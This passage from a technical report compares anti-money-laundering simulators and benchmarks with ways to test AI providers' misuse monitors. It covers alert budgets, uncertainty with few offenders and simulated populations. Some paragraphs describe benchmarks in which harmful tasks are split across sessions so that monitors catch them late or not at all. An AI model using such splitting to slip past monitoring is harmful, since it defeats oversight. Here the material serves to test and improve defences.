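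The distinction matters for AMLGentex, because Östman and colleagues tuned its published dataset towards a "false positive rate" of 98%. An optimiser adjusted the launderers' behaviour, such as the size of their payments, so that a decision tree trained on the data would have roughly that rate. The paper doesn't define the rate, but its appendix describes the tuning objective as average precision at high recall, so the target is best read as 98% of alerts being false, or a precision of 2%.

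This makes the dataset very hard. Of its 100,000 accounts, 1,850 are used to launder money, so 98.15% of alerts on randomly chosen accounts would be false. A decision tree with a false alert share of 98% is barely better than that. In a bank where one account in a thousand is used to launder money, the same 98% would mean alerts 20 times better than chance. Östman and colleagues wanted data that would challenge older methods, and this dataset does, but a false alert share taken from real banks is a realistic target only if the simulated prevalence is realistic too.

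### Measures tied to an alert budget

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers mostly needs to know how many offenders they will find. One suitable measure is recall at a population alert rate, which is the share of offenders the monitor catches when it flags a fixed share of all accounts. If recall is r, the share of accounts that belong to offenders is π, and the alert rate is a, then precision is rπ/a. A provider that can review 1,000 of its million accounts has an alert rate of 0.1%. If 100 of the million accounts belong to offenders, precision is 8% at 80% recall, and it can't exceed 10% even if the monitor catches all 100.

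*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (Korolev, 2026) uses this measure for a system that screens blockchain addresses for financial crime. The system scores every address and sets the threshold from all the scores, so the operator knows the number of alerts in advance. On Ethereum, the system caught 94% of 12,656 known criminal addresses at an alert rate of 1%, 85% at 0.1% and 67% at 0.01%.

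Korolev avoids calling the alert rate a false positive rate because some flagged addresses may belong to unidentified criminals. At the 0.1% alert rate, the system flags about 323,000 Ethereum addresses, of which only about 3% are known to be criminal. Some of the rest may be criminal too, so the true precision could be about 3% or much higher.

Tied scores can make the number of alerts differ from what the nominal alert rate implies. On another network, Base, an alert rate of 0.01% should produce about 13,100 alerts, but Korolev reports only 281 because many addresses share the score at the threshold. The reported recall at this setting is 37% of 63,432 known positives, or more than 23,000 addresses, which is impossible with only 281 alerts. Perhaps the recall calculation included the tied addresses while the alert count left them out. As Korolev recommends, the actual number of alerts should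 appear next to any recall at a nominal rate.

Östman and colleagues instead use average precision at recall levels above 0.6 as their main measure for AMLGentex, because they consider missing a launderer especially serious. This indicates how many false alerts a bank must accept to catch most launderers, which may be more than any bank could review. With a precision of 2% at a recall of 60%, a monitor on their dataset would flag 55,500 accounts, more than half the total, to catch 1,110 launderers. The measure also doesn't reflect how well the monitor orders its first alerts, which are the only ones that matter to a small team.

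Östman and colleagues' code now offers more tuning options. Its page describes tuning the data for precision or recall among the top K alerts, at a capped false positive rate, or above a minimum recall. The example cap is 1%, which makes sense only if the false positive rate means the share of negatives that are flagged. For AI providers, the top-K option seems most natural for account-level monitors with human reviewers. A cap on the false positive rate makes more sense for a classifier that blocks answers automatically, because it has no review queue.

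### How much a few offenders can prove

All these measures need confirmed positives, and estimates based on only a few are very uncertain. Suppose a provider learns of 20 offenders from outside sources, and its classifier had flagged all of them. The one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is still only 86%, because a classifier with that recall would flag all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). If the classifier had flagged 18 of the 20, the 95% interval would run from about 68% to 99%.

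A classifier must catch 59 out of 59 offenders to support a claim of at least 95% recall, and 299 out of 299 to support a claim of at least 99%. A tester comparing two classifiers would need about 200 offenders for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% recall, though fewer might be enough if both were tested on the same people.

Small samples are better at exposing a bad monitor than at confirming a good one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated quality check on a food-ordering chatbot with a full human review. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch (interval for the catch rate 6–55%) and none of 23 defects in another (0–14%). Both intervals are wide, but the second is low enough to rule out a good check.

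Measuring the false positive rate also takes a large sample of innocent users. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 innocent accounts, its false positive rate could still be 0.3%. At the million-account provider, that rate would mean 3,000 false alerts and a precision of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 innocent accounts with no false alerts, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

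A simulator can generate as many offenders and innocent users as the tester wants, but these calculations treat cases as independent. Laundering schemes in the AMLGentex dataset involve between 5 and 20 accounts, so 100 laundering accounts might come from only ten schemes, and a monitor that detects one account in a scheme may well detect the others. The number of schemes is then a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of accounts. Generating more offenders also narrows the interval only for the kind of offender simulated.

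### Estimating how many offenders there are

A provider would also like to know the prevalence itself. The share of accounts that a monitor flags is a = rπ + f(1 − π), and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and used for medical screening tests:

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the million-account example, a is 0.10899%, so the formula correctly gives (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%. But the provider doesn't know f exactly. If it estimated f as 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give a negative number of offenders. An estimate of 0.09% would give 211 offenders, about twice the true number.

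The correction fails here because prevalence is far below the false positive rate. Almost all the alerts are false, so the estimate of the few true ones is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. If 1% of accounts belonged to offenders, the same mistake of using 0.11% for f would change the estimate only from 1% to 0.99%. To get within 50 of the true 100 offenders with 95% confidence, the provider would have to measure f on about 1.9 million innocent accounts, which is more than it has. Even if it knew f exactly, random variation in the number of false alerts would typically put the estimate anywhere from about 30 to 170.

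*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI judges, which are language models that grade text in place of people. It adds confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. An estimate of zero may therefore have been negative before this adjustment. The paper's variance formula also suggests that when positives are rare, nearly all human labels should go to innocent cases, because errors in r then have little effect compared with errors in f.

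Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, meaning that the judge hardly distinguishes good answers from bad. Reusing error rates measured on one AI model to judge another can be worse. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, doing so gave high confidence that the worse model was better. When misuse is rare, the estimate can be useless even if r − f is large, as in the million-account example, where r − f is 0.899. The warning about reuse is especially relevant to simulators, because a false positive rate measured on simulated users could easily be off by a tenth for real ones.

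Other methods don't solve the shortage of positives. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers estimators that use human labels more efficiently, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method. But about nine in ten random samples of 1,000 accounts from the example population would contain no offenders, leaving nothing for the human labels to correct. And if a monitor flags nothing, as the chatbot check in Zhang and colleagues' study did in one batch, its alert rate doesn't show how many problems it missed.

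*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical approach, which Pinterest has used daily for over a year. The company samples viewed posts, favouring those with many views or a high risk score from a model. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest weights each post to offset its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the prevalence and the labeller's false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. They recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the million-account example it is about nine tenths, a level at which the correction would be most necessary but also least reliable.

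Risk-weighted sampling could greatly reduce the number of accounts an AI provider has to review, but it only helps with offenders whom the provider's risk model already scores as high-risk. Suppose the model puts 90 of the 100 offenders among the riskiest 10,000 accounts. If investigators review 1,000 of those accounts, they should find about nine offenders, enough for a rough estimate. If they review another 1,000 from the remaining 990,000, they have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten offenders there. Finding one would raise the estimate for that group from zero to 990 offenders, because each reviewed account represents 990 accounts.

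## Generating a population and its hidden offenders

A simulator's author decides who the offenders are, so there are no missing ones to search for, but the author must also invent everyone else. If the ordinary customers all behave alike, any launderer will stand out. If the launderers follow a few fixed scripts, a detector can score well by learning those scripts.

AML researchers have created such populations in two ways. One is agent-based simulation, in which a program simulates many actors, called agents, that each make payments by their own rules. (Most of these agents are simple sets of rules, not AI agents.) The other is to fit a statistical model to a bank's real records and generate new records from it.

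### From mobile money to a virtual economy

The main line of agent-based simulators began with mobile payments. *Paysim* (Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson, 2016) simulated a mobile money service and used a real dataset to make the payments realistic. A follow-up, *Analysis of fraud controls using the PaySim financial simulator*, added malicious behaviour and used the simulation to choose thresholds for fraud controls. A service normally has to use such controls for months before it learns how they affect honest customers.

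PaySim generates payments independently across accounts, as Östman and colleagues point out, so it has no lasting network through which money could travel. IBM's AMLSim added one. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) describes a prototype that first generated a network with a chosen distribution of connections, then used PaySim to produce payments over time. A small number of accounts followed suspicious patterns that the researchers had defined with expert advice. The test network had a million accounts and nine million links.

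The released version of *AMLSim* (Suzumura and Kanezashi, 2021) lets users specify accounts, connections and laundering patterns in separate files. The program lists the accounts and payments that belong to laundering patterns, and an optional script checks whether the patterns match the specification. The check is worth running because Östman and colleagues report that the patterns sometimes don't match. They also criticise AMLSim because no money enters or leaves the network and because it mainly covers layering, the middle stage of laundering.

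AMLworld, which Altman and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the closed network with a small economy. People work for companies and buy from them, companies supply one another, and both can hold accounts at several banks or hide behind shell companies. Some of them earn money from nine kinds of crime, including smuggling, extortion and embezzlement, and have to launder it. The economy is hard to control, and Altman and colleagues warn that small changes to the settings can greatly alter totals such as the laundering rate. They released six datasets but withheld the program because they thought launderers could use it to practise evading detectors.

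AMLGentex (2025) returned to AMLSim's design and added income, spending, cash and all three stages of laundering. Its code is public.

### A model fitted to a bank's alerts

Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, used a statistical approach. Spar Nord, a Danish bank, gave them 20,000 alerts on private customers from 2020 and 2021, with up to a year of each customer's payments before the alert. The synthetic version, SynthAML, has the same number of alerts and over 16 million payments.

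They used a Gaussian copula, a method that models the distribution of each variable separately from the relationships between variables. The software first finds a standard curve that fits each variable, such as payment size. It converts every value to its percentile on that curve, converts the percentile to a point on a bell curve, and measures the correlations between the converted variables. To generate a new record, it draws bell-curve points with those correlations and reverses the conversion.

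Because each alert has many payments, Jensen and colleagues applied the method at two levels. They fitted a copula to the payments behind each alert and added its parameters to that alert's row in the table of alerts. Then they fitted another copula to the extended table. A draw from this second model gives an alert's date, its outcome and a set of parameters, which the software uses to generate the alert's payments.

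The advantage is that nobody has to guess how bank customers behave, although the smooth curves do remove the real customers' preference for round amounts. The disadvantages come from the records. The label shows only whether the bank reported the alert to the authorities, which it did for about 17% of the synthetic alerts. Each payment has a time, a direction, a type and a size but no counterparty, so a tester can't follow money from one account to another. The data also leaves out everyone who never raised an alert. (Östman and colleagues give the dataset 440,000 clients, but that is the number of clients the bank has.)

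If an AI provider fitted a model to its banned accounts, the last problem would be worse, because the model would generate more of the offenders the provider already catches. An agent-based simulator can include offenders nobody has caught, but only by relying on its author's assumptions about what they do.

### How AMLGentex builds its accounts

AMLGentex generates its data in seven steps.

1. The program draws each account's number of incoming and outgoing links from a distribution in which most accounts have few links and a handful have many. With the settings for the released dataset, the share of accounts with at least k links in one direction starts out as 1/k². Three quarters of accounts therefore have a single incoming link, 1% have ten or more, and about ten accounts in 100,000 have a hundred or more.
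2. It fits normal payment patterns into this network, such as regular payments between two accounts or a "fan-in", where several accounts pay one. It discards any pattern that finds no suitable place. For the released data, Östman and colleagues tried to place 80,000 of each kind.
3. It injects the laundering patterns whether they fit or not, and creates new links where necessary. Some accounts join more than one scheme. By the paper's formula, the published setting would put about 89% of laundering accounts in one pattern and most of the rest in two. The program then removes accounts that ended up in no pattern at all.
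4. A source outside the network pays monthly incomes, drawn from Swedish statistics for the account holder's age. A "sink" receives whatever people spend outside the network. An account is more likely to spend when its balance is above its recent average.
5. The program draws payment amounts from two overlapping bell curves. Normal payments average 637 kronor with a standard deviation of 300, and laundering payments average 799 with a standard deviation of 163. No payment can exceed the account's balance.
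6. Some launderers receive their criminal money in cash, which the program keeps in a separate balance that the bank can't see. They may then live on the cash while their bank balance sits idle, which gives the bank a weak clue.
7. The program divides the period into time windows and summarises each account's activity in every window, for instance by the total it spent and the number of different accounts that paid it.

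The released dataset covers 100,000 accounts, spread evenly over 12 institutions, for 112 days in four 28-day windows. Of these accounts, 1,850 take part in laundering, but they also make normal payments, and only 0.28% of all payments are laundering. About half of a launderer's neighbours in the network are launderers, while 98% of an honest account's neighbours are honest.

The overlap in the fifth step keeps a detector from relying on payment size. Dividing one curve by the other shows that the most suspicious size, about 870 kronor, is only about 2.2 times as common among laundering payments as among normal ones. A payment of that size has roughly a 0.6% chance of being laundering, compared with 0.28% for payments overall. A user who wants an easier dataset can move the two averages further apart.

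In the paper's version, the program picks new launderers at random. Östman and colleagues have since changed the code to favour well-connected accounts, accounts with larger balances and accounts in the same city as other launderers. Each time the program selects an account, it reduces that account's selection weight, by default to 30% of its previous value. They also added an option to make payments evenly or in bursts. Another option keeps all the accounts in a scheme together in either the training data or the test data. Without it, a model could train on part of a scheme and score well by recognising the rest.

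### One injected pattern by hand

Here is a small example of what these steps produce, adapted from the AMLGentex paper with invented amounts and dates. Suppose the network has six accounts, A to F. B, C and D link to A, A links to B, and E links to F.

The program first places the normal patterns. A fan-in, in which three accounts pay one, fits at A, and a mutual pattern, in which two accounts pay each other, fits at A and B. The program drops a fan-out, in which one account pays three others, because no account has three outgoing links.

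Next, the program selects accounts A, B and F and injects a laundering cycle. The link from A to B already exists, but the program has to add links from B to F and from F to A. Before the cycle starts, A receives 1,000 kronor of criminal money along with its salary. In this example, each account keeps a tenth of what it receives.

| Day | Payment | Amount (kronor) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A to B | 900 | 1 |
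| 30 | B to F | 810 | 2 |
| 33 | F to A | 729 | 2 |

A then spends the 729 kronor outside the network. The program labels the three transfers as laundering and A, B and F as laundering accounts. C and D remain innocent, even though both pay a launderer. The program removes E, which belongs to no pattern.

In the table of features, account A has one extra outgoing payment in the first window and one extra incoming payment, from a new counterparty, in the second. Both amounts are ordinary, and nothing in A's row shows that the money came back. A decision tree that scores each row separately has almost no evidence of the loop. A graph neural network also receives the links between accounts, so it at least has the information needed to find it.

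### Which payments count as laundering

AMLworld labels more payments as laundering than AMLGentex does. It marks criminal money at its source and keeps the mark through every later transfer, even when the money mixes with legal income. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering.

This rule produces many positives that don't look like laundering. AMLworld includes eight standard patterns, such as cycles and fan-ins, but only about a fifth of the laundering payments in one of its large datasets fit one. The rest are criminals spending their money on things like wages and supplies. A detector that found every instance of the eight patterns and nothing else would therefore have a recall of about 20%.

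Altman and colleagues made three pairs of datasets, each pair with a higher and a lower laundering rate, and tested several detectors on them. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a decision-tree method given extra features describing the network, and for PNA, a graph neural network that they didn't run on the large datasets.

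| Dataset | Laundering payments | XGBoost F1 | PNA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, higher rate | 1 in 981 | 63% | 57% |
| Small, lower rate | 1 in 1,942 | 27% | 16% |
| Medium, higher rate | 1 in 905 | 66% | 60% |
| Medium, lower rate | 1 in 1,948 | 28% | 28% |
| Large, higher rate | 1 in 807 | 43% | – |
| Large, lower rate | 1 in 1,750 | 24% | – |

Halving the rate of laundering lowers precision even if the detector works equally well, but this explains only a small part of the drop. On the small higher-rate set, PNA had a recall of 53% and a precision of 58%. If only the rate had changed, its precision on the lower-rate set would have been about 42% and its F1 about 47%, but its actual F1 was 16%.

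Altman and colleagues explain that criminals in the lower-rate sets launder less often and their schemes take longer, so each scheme is harder to spot. The detectors also had fewer examples to learn from. On the medium-sized data, PNA scored 37% on the lower-rate set after training on higher-rate data, compared with 28% after training on the lower-rate set itself. However, on the small lower-rate set, PNA and XGBoost models trained on higher-rate data had an F1 of zero, even though both datasets came from the same generator. After a little further training on the lower-rate set, PNA reached 27%.

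Someone testing an AI misuse monitor could easily make the same two changes at once by making each simulated offender less active, which lowers prevalence but also makes each offender harder to catch. Removing some offenders and leaving the others unchanged would show the effect of rarity alone.

### Ordinary AI users

AMLGentex describes each account holder by little more than an age, an income and a set of connections, which is enough to generate payments. A simulated AI user would need a reason for each request, so the simulator would have to give each user a job or course of study, some outside interests, and habits such as when they work and how carefully they phrase a question.

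Researchers have recently begun to generate people like this with language models, though for other purposes. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes a consumer simulator that generates several years of activity per person. Each person has a personality and a stage of life, and the simulator selects wants to match from a library based on real user reviews. It also adds misclicks and accounts shared by several people. Shared accounts would help test account-level monitors, since a parent's chemistry work and a teenager's questions about explosions could look alarming together.

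*SentinelBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long monitoring tasks, has 100 fictitious people whose details stay consistent across ten simulated applications. *ProfiLLM* (2025) collected dozens of profiles of real people, grouped similar ones, and generated hundreds of synthetic users from the centres of the groups. These users then held thousands of conversations with a chatbot for computer security problems.

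Banking research has exposed some weaknesses of the approach. In *Truman* (2025), Kute, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play 50 bank customers, who made 33,041 lawful payments. The model produced disproportionately many multiples of five and ten, a pattern absent from the examples in its instructions. It also produced biased data when told to randomise, so the researchers randomised the customers' attributes themselves. The writing of simulated chatbot users probably has similar biases, and a monitor could learn to recognise those instead of misuse. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for measuring how far simulated users differ from real ones.

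Generating text also takes much more computation than drawing numbers. A population the size of AMLGentex's, with one conversation per user per day for 112 days, would need 11.2 million conversations. An AI provider could avoid generating most of these by using its real traffic, where privacy rules allow, and simulating only the offenders. The real offenders hidden in that traffic would count as innocent, but the error should be small. In the earlier million-account example, it would raise the monitor's measured false positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.109%.

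### Experts who look like offenders

AMLGentex includes fan-ins and fan-outs in both its normal and its laundering patterns. A club treasurer who collects fees and a launderer who collects criminal proceeds both receive money from many accounts. Virologists, chemists and security researchers are the treasurer's equivalents among AI users. The chemical-weapons classifiers' 26% false positive rate on graduate-level chemistry questions suggests that a simulator without these users would greatly understate false positives.

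A simulator can label these people correctly because it sets each one's reason for asking. A virologist is still labeled innocent even if an offender sends the same request. This would remove a weakness of labels based on content, which can count flagging an honest researcher as a correct detection.

Controlling the overlap between experts and offenders is harder. AMLGentex sets the overlap with just two averages and two standard deviations, but no such numbers describe a conversation. A tester could instead choose what share of an offender's requests a lawful expert might also make, then check how well a classifier that scores single exchanges separates the two groups. The tester would also have to choose how many offenders are experts themselves, much as AMLGentex's new code sets how many launderers have large balances.

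Language models don't produce borderline requests reliably. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a model that is simply asked for "unsafe" examples relies on its training to decide what is unsafe, not on the policy under test, and many of its examples are harmless. In a simulator, some users labelled as offenders would therefore never ask for anything prohibited, and a monitor that correctly ignored them would appear to have poor recall.

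### Misuse campaigns that last for weeks

The AI equivalent of a laundering pattern would be a script for a harmful project, with its steps spread over days or weeks and perhaps over several accounts. Between steps, the offender would also use the AI system for ordinary things. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulates bank customers in this way, temporarily replacing a customer's normal behaviour with a laundering scheme and then restoring it. Each scheme has a low, medium or high level of sophistication. At the low level, for example, money passes through two or three layers of accounts, and at the high level through five to eight, with irregular delays. A tester could use these levels to see whether a monitor catches only the less sophisticated offenders.

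The closest existing work to a simulated population of AI users with hidden offenders comes from computer security. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma et al., 2025) used language models to simulate the staff of a 20-person technology company, finance company and medical institution for a month. Each simulated employee had a role, a personality and a memory of earlier days, and they held meetings, sent emails and worked on documents. Some also attacked their own organisation, using 15 types of attack such as theft of intellectual property, while continuing their normal work to avoid detection.

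Existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.83 on this data, compared with 0.99 on CERT, an older synthetic dataset whose employees follow repetitive rules. The more varied behaviour evidently made detection harder. However, about 5 billion of the 25 billion log entries come from attacks, and even one attacker is 5% of the 20 employees. The data can therefore be used to test how well a detector separates attackers from colleagues, but the precision measured would be far higher than in a setting where offenders are rare.

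Two recent benchmarks for AI systems spread attacks over time. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) divides 26 attack scenarios into 109 user messages among roughly 1,100 sessions, around 1,000 of which contain no attack. Every scenario covers at least two stages of an attack and 14 cover three or more, so a monitor can't succeed by guarding a single session. This resembles a hidden campaign much more closely than a list of harmful prompts does, although attacks are still far more common than in ordinary use.

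*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses synthetic records of AI agents at work, including harmful tasks split into smaller ones. On these split tasks, monitors that focused on the agent's actions raised their first alert during the harmful part in only 33–50% of the harmful records. A score for the whole record would still count an alert at the wrong moment as a success. The monitors also flagged cases where the agent had refused to help.

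Split tasks raise the same labelling question as AMLworld and AMLGentex. A fraudster might ask an AI system to write a false investment brochure, and then to tidy up a spreadsheet of victims' addresses. A simulator that follows AMLworld and marks everything that serves the crime would label both requests positive, while one that marks only steps that break the provider's rules might label the spreadsheet request innocent. The broader rule makes sense for an account-level monitor, which should find the fraudster. But it would penalise a classifier that scores single exchanges for missing some requests it had no way to recognise as part of a crime.

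### Synthetic examples of rare abuse

Most work on synthetic abuse generates separate texts instead of people with histories, and uses the texts mainly to train classifiers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that classifiers trained on labels from several language models have matched classifiers trained on human labels. In one study of financial texts, however, adding examples written by GPT-4 helped less as their number grew. The survey also warns that synthetic data can pass on the biases of the model that generated it.

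Such biases are a particular problem in a test. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) generated computer logs in which 1% of entries came from insider attacks, then asked language models to find the attacks. This rate is more realistic than Chimera's. But if similar models generate the attacks and look for them, both may rely on the same patterns, which real attacks may not follow.

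*Fence* (2026) tries to make synthetic examples more realistic by setting two language models against each other. One writes examples, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. The second model therefore needs real examples. Providers should have enough of these for common abuse such as spam, but a provider with only a handful of confirmed cases of biological misuse could do little more than teach the first model to imitate those cases.

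Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE-G*, use synthetic examples to search for real ones. A language model writes a few examples of the abuse. A program links these to real texts with similar meanings, and a person or another model labels the most likely candidates. The search then repeats from each confirmed case. The researchers, most of them at Google, have used the method in practice for many abuse policies, often with few or no labelled examples.

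They tested it on 39,565 social media comments, of which 2,598 (6.6%) counted as positive because at least one annotator had marked them as targeting transgender people. The search began with only 19 synthetic comments. Once 2.4% of the real comments had been labelled, it had found 28.6% of the positives, about 12 times as many as random sampling would find. This implies that nearly four in five of the labelled comments were positive. Once 5% had been labelled, it had found 40.8% of the positives, and the proportion of labelled comments that were positive had fallen to just over half.

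An AI provider could write a few conversations typical of a harmful project, search its records for similar ones, and use any it confirmed as real positives for testing a monitor. However, the comments in the experiment were far less rare than dangerous misuse probably is. Tavakkol and colleagues show mathematically that more varied starting examples find more of the positives, but can also lead to more wasted labelling when the examples are mostly accurate. Because the search relies on similarity, it would probably still miss an offender whose conversations resemble neither the starting examples nor any case found along the way.

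## What each monitor can see

A simulator logs every payment in its invented economy, which is far more than any real bank has. To test a bank's monitor fairly, the tester has to hide most of that log. The tester can then compare the results with and without the hidden payments to find how many launderers the bank misses because of its limited view and how many because its detector is poor, which can't be determined from real records.

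### Reducing the network to one bank's records

The test has four steps.

1. Generate the complete network, including each account's bank and the identity of every launderer.
2. Keep only the records that one bank would have.
3. Recalculate every account's features from those records alone.
4. Train and test a detector on the result, then repeat with wider views, using the same offenders and the same alert budget.

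The third step is easy to get wrong. If the tester calculates how many accounts a sum has passed through before deleting the other banks' payments, the detector still has information that no single bank could have. AMLGentex avoids this by calculating each institution's features only from what that institution can observe.

Rescaling features can also make models perform worse. In *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied 1.4 million transactions in seven markets. Most of their models did worse when they normalised features such as payment size separately in each country, because the same rescaled value then stood for very different amounts in different countries. They switched to fixed limits that apply everywhere.

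The second step depends on what counts as a bank's own records. For example, a laundering cycle might run through three accounts spread at random over 12 equally large banks. If each bank has a record of every payment into or out of its accounts, a bank that holds at least two of the three accounts can see the whole cycle, because every payment enters or leaves one of them. This happens about 24% of the time. If the tester keeps only payments between two customers of the same bank, one bank must hold all three accounts, which happens only 0.7% of the time. A published result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which payments were included in each bank's records.

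### Sharing data and sharing models

Altman and colleagues compared three arrangements for the 30 busiest banks in their AMLworld data. In each, a decision-tree model used extra features that describe the network around a payment.

- **Private graph, private model.** Each bank calculates the network features from its own customers' transactions and trains its own model.
- **Private graph, shared model.** Each bank still calculates the features from its own transactions, but the banks pool the results, without account numbers, to train one model.
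- **Shared graph, shared model.** The banks pool all their transactions, calculate the features from the whole network and train one model.

Detection generally improved when the banks shared a model, and improved further when they also shared the graph. Sharing only the model gives it more examples to learn from without letting any bank see more of the graph. If a tester skipped this step, they might credit the wider view with an improvement that came from the extra training data.

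Pooling still requires banks to hand over transaction records, which federated learning avoids. Each bank trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round of training. Östman and colleagues tried this with the 12 institutions in their AMLGentex dataset. As more institutions joined, every type of model except logistic regression improved, but only slightly. Models trained on the pooled data did much better. Even with 60% of the labels, their average precision at high recall was close to 0.15, about eight times what random flagging would give.

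A bank can learn what laundering looks like elsewhere through parameter averaging, but this doesn't help it follow money that leaves for another institution. Östman and colleagues suggest methods that also use the links between institutions. Their simulator gives all 12 institutions similar customers, so the experiment can't show how well averaging works when banks have different customers, such as students at one and importers at another.

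Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that, in a system where institutions also share abstracted information about their networks, federated training improved detection as much as pooling the data did. The system had a false positive rate of about 6% and missed about 5.5% of suspicious cases. Since fewer than 1% of the transactions were suspicious, at least 86% of its alerts would be false.

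### Projects Aurora and Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has run two larger experiments with wider views. The first, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), compared the views from one institution, from one country and across borders. According to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the synthetic data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The team ran a rule-based monitor and four machine learning models on all three views.

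| View | Detector | Launderers detected | False positives (rules at one institution = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | Rules | Up to 25% | 100 |
| One institution | Machine learning | More than 50% | About 60 |
| One country | Machine learning | – | About 25 |
| Across borders | Graph neural network | About 80% | About 20 at best |

The BIS Innovation Hub's web page *Project Aurora* reports up to three times more laundering detected and up to 80% fewer false positives. Both figures compare the best new system with rules at a single institution, so they combine the effects of a better detector and a wider view. Among the machine learning models, widening the view raised detection from somewhat over 50% to about 80%, a factor of 1.6 at most. The wider view had a larger effect on false positives, which fell from about 60 to 25 with a national view alone.

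The benefit also depended heavily on the detector. The graph neural network, which can use the links between accounts, gained the most. Logistic regression and a method that looks for unusual accounts gained little. If the team had tested only those two, it might have concluded that the view hardly matters.

Aurora also tested ways to pool data without exposing customers. The team first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, but the encrypted transactions were too large to handle. The team then encrypted only the sensitive identifiers and added random noise to the other transaction data. It used these tools in four arrangements: one pool per country, one pool across borders, national pools linked by federated learning, and federated learning throughout. The cross-border pool worked best in the simulation, but it would also face the most legal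 obstacles, such as rules that keep data within a country.

In the second experiment, *Project Hertha*, the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England tested whether the operator of a national payment system could help banks find launderers. The synthetic data covers 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds. Each bank has detailed information about its own customers, including their cash and card use. The operator can follow payments between all the banks, but it has only each payment's time, amount and purpose, and a pseudonym for each party.

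| Share of illicit accounts found | Bank alone | Operator alone | Bank using the operator's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |
| Kinds of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |

All three monitors flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so the comparison is fair. The project reports an overall gain of 12% more illicit accounts found, an increase of five percentage points. It also reports a 12% gain in average precision, from 0.44 to 0.50, but a chart in the same document gives the banks' starting value as 0.48, which would make the gain only about 4%.

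The improvement was largest for schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and for some of these the accuracy doubled. The operator did much worse on schemes with few accounts and a mix of payment methods. Banks that relied entirely on the operator's score did worse than banks that ignored it. Banks did best when they added the score to their own models, which could learn when it was useful.

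Hertha's gains are smaller than Aurora's, probably in part because its banks already knew so much about their customers. An AI provider is like those banks because it can read everything a user asks. Adding limited outside data might therefore improve its monitoring only a little on average, but help a lot with the few offenders who spread their activity widely.

### How long a record the monitor needs

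What a monitor can see also depends on how long it has been watching. Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020), in *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces*, varied both what an observer could see and for how long. Their simulator gives each customer goals, such as paying a bill or laundering money, and uses planning software to find actions that achieve them. The criminals have ordinary goals too. A classifier compares each new customer's record with 20 training records, half of them from criminals, and assigns the label of the most similar one.

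With everything a bank would normally know, the classifier labelled all 20 test customers correctly. It needed one observation on average to settle on an answer, or 5.5 if it saw only transactions. These scores were partly an accident, because only criminals founded companies in the first version and the classifier had learned this pattern. Borrajo and colleagues then let ordinary customers found companies too. On the longest records, the classifier still labelled all 20 customers correctly with the bank's full view, but it mislabelled two (90% accuracy) with transactions alone and three (85%) with only the customer's connections to people and companies.

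The experiment on time used the first version and the bank's view. It varied the length of the record and the chance that a customer would take up a new goal at each step. Multiplying the two gives the average number of goals in a record, which predicts the results well.

| Average number of goals in the record | Customers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| About 1 | 55–80% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 70–80% |
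| 4 or more | 95–100% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The number of goals mattered more than the length of the record, so a long record of an inactive customer was no better than a short record of a busy one. A month of history might therefore be enough for a provider to recognise someone who works on a harmful project every day, but not someone who returns to it every few weeks.

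### The equivalent views of AI use

An AI user's activity can be visible to a monitor at several levels, most of which have a rough equivalent in banking.

| View | What the monitor can examine | What it misses | Rough banking equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | A request and its answer | Everything before and after | One payment |
| One conversation | A series of exchanges | The user's other conversations | A short run of payments |
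| One account | All the history the provider keeps | The user's other accounts | One bank account |
| Linked accounts | Accounts the provider ties to one person or group | Accounts it fails to link | A customer's accounts at one bank |
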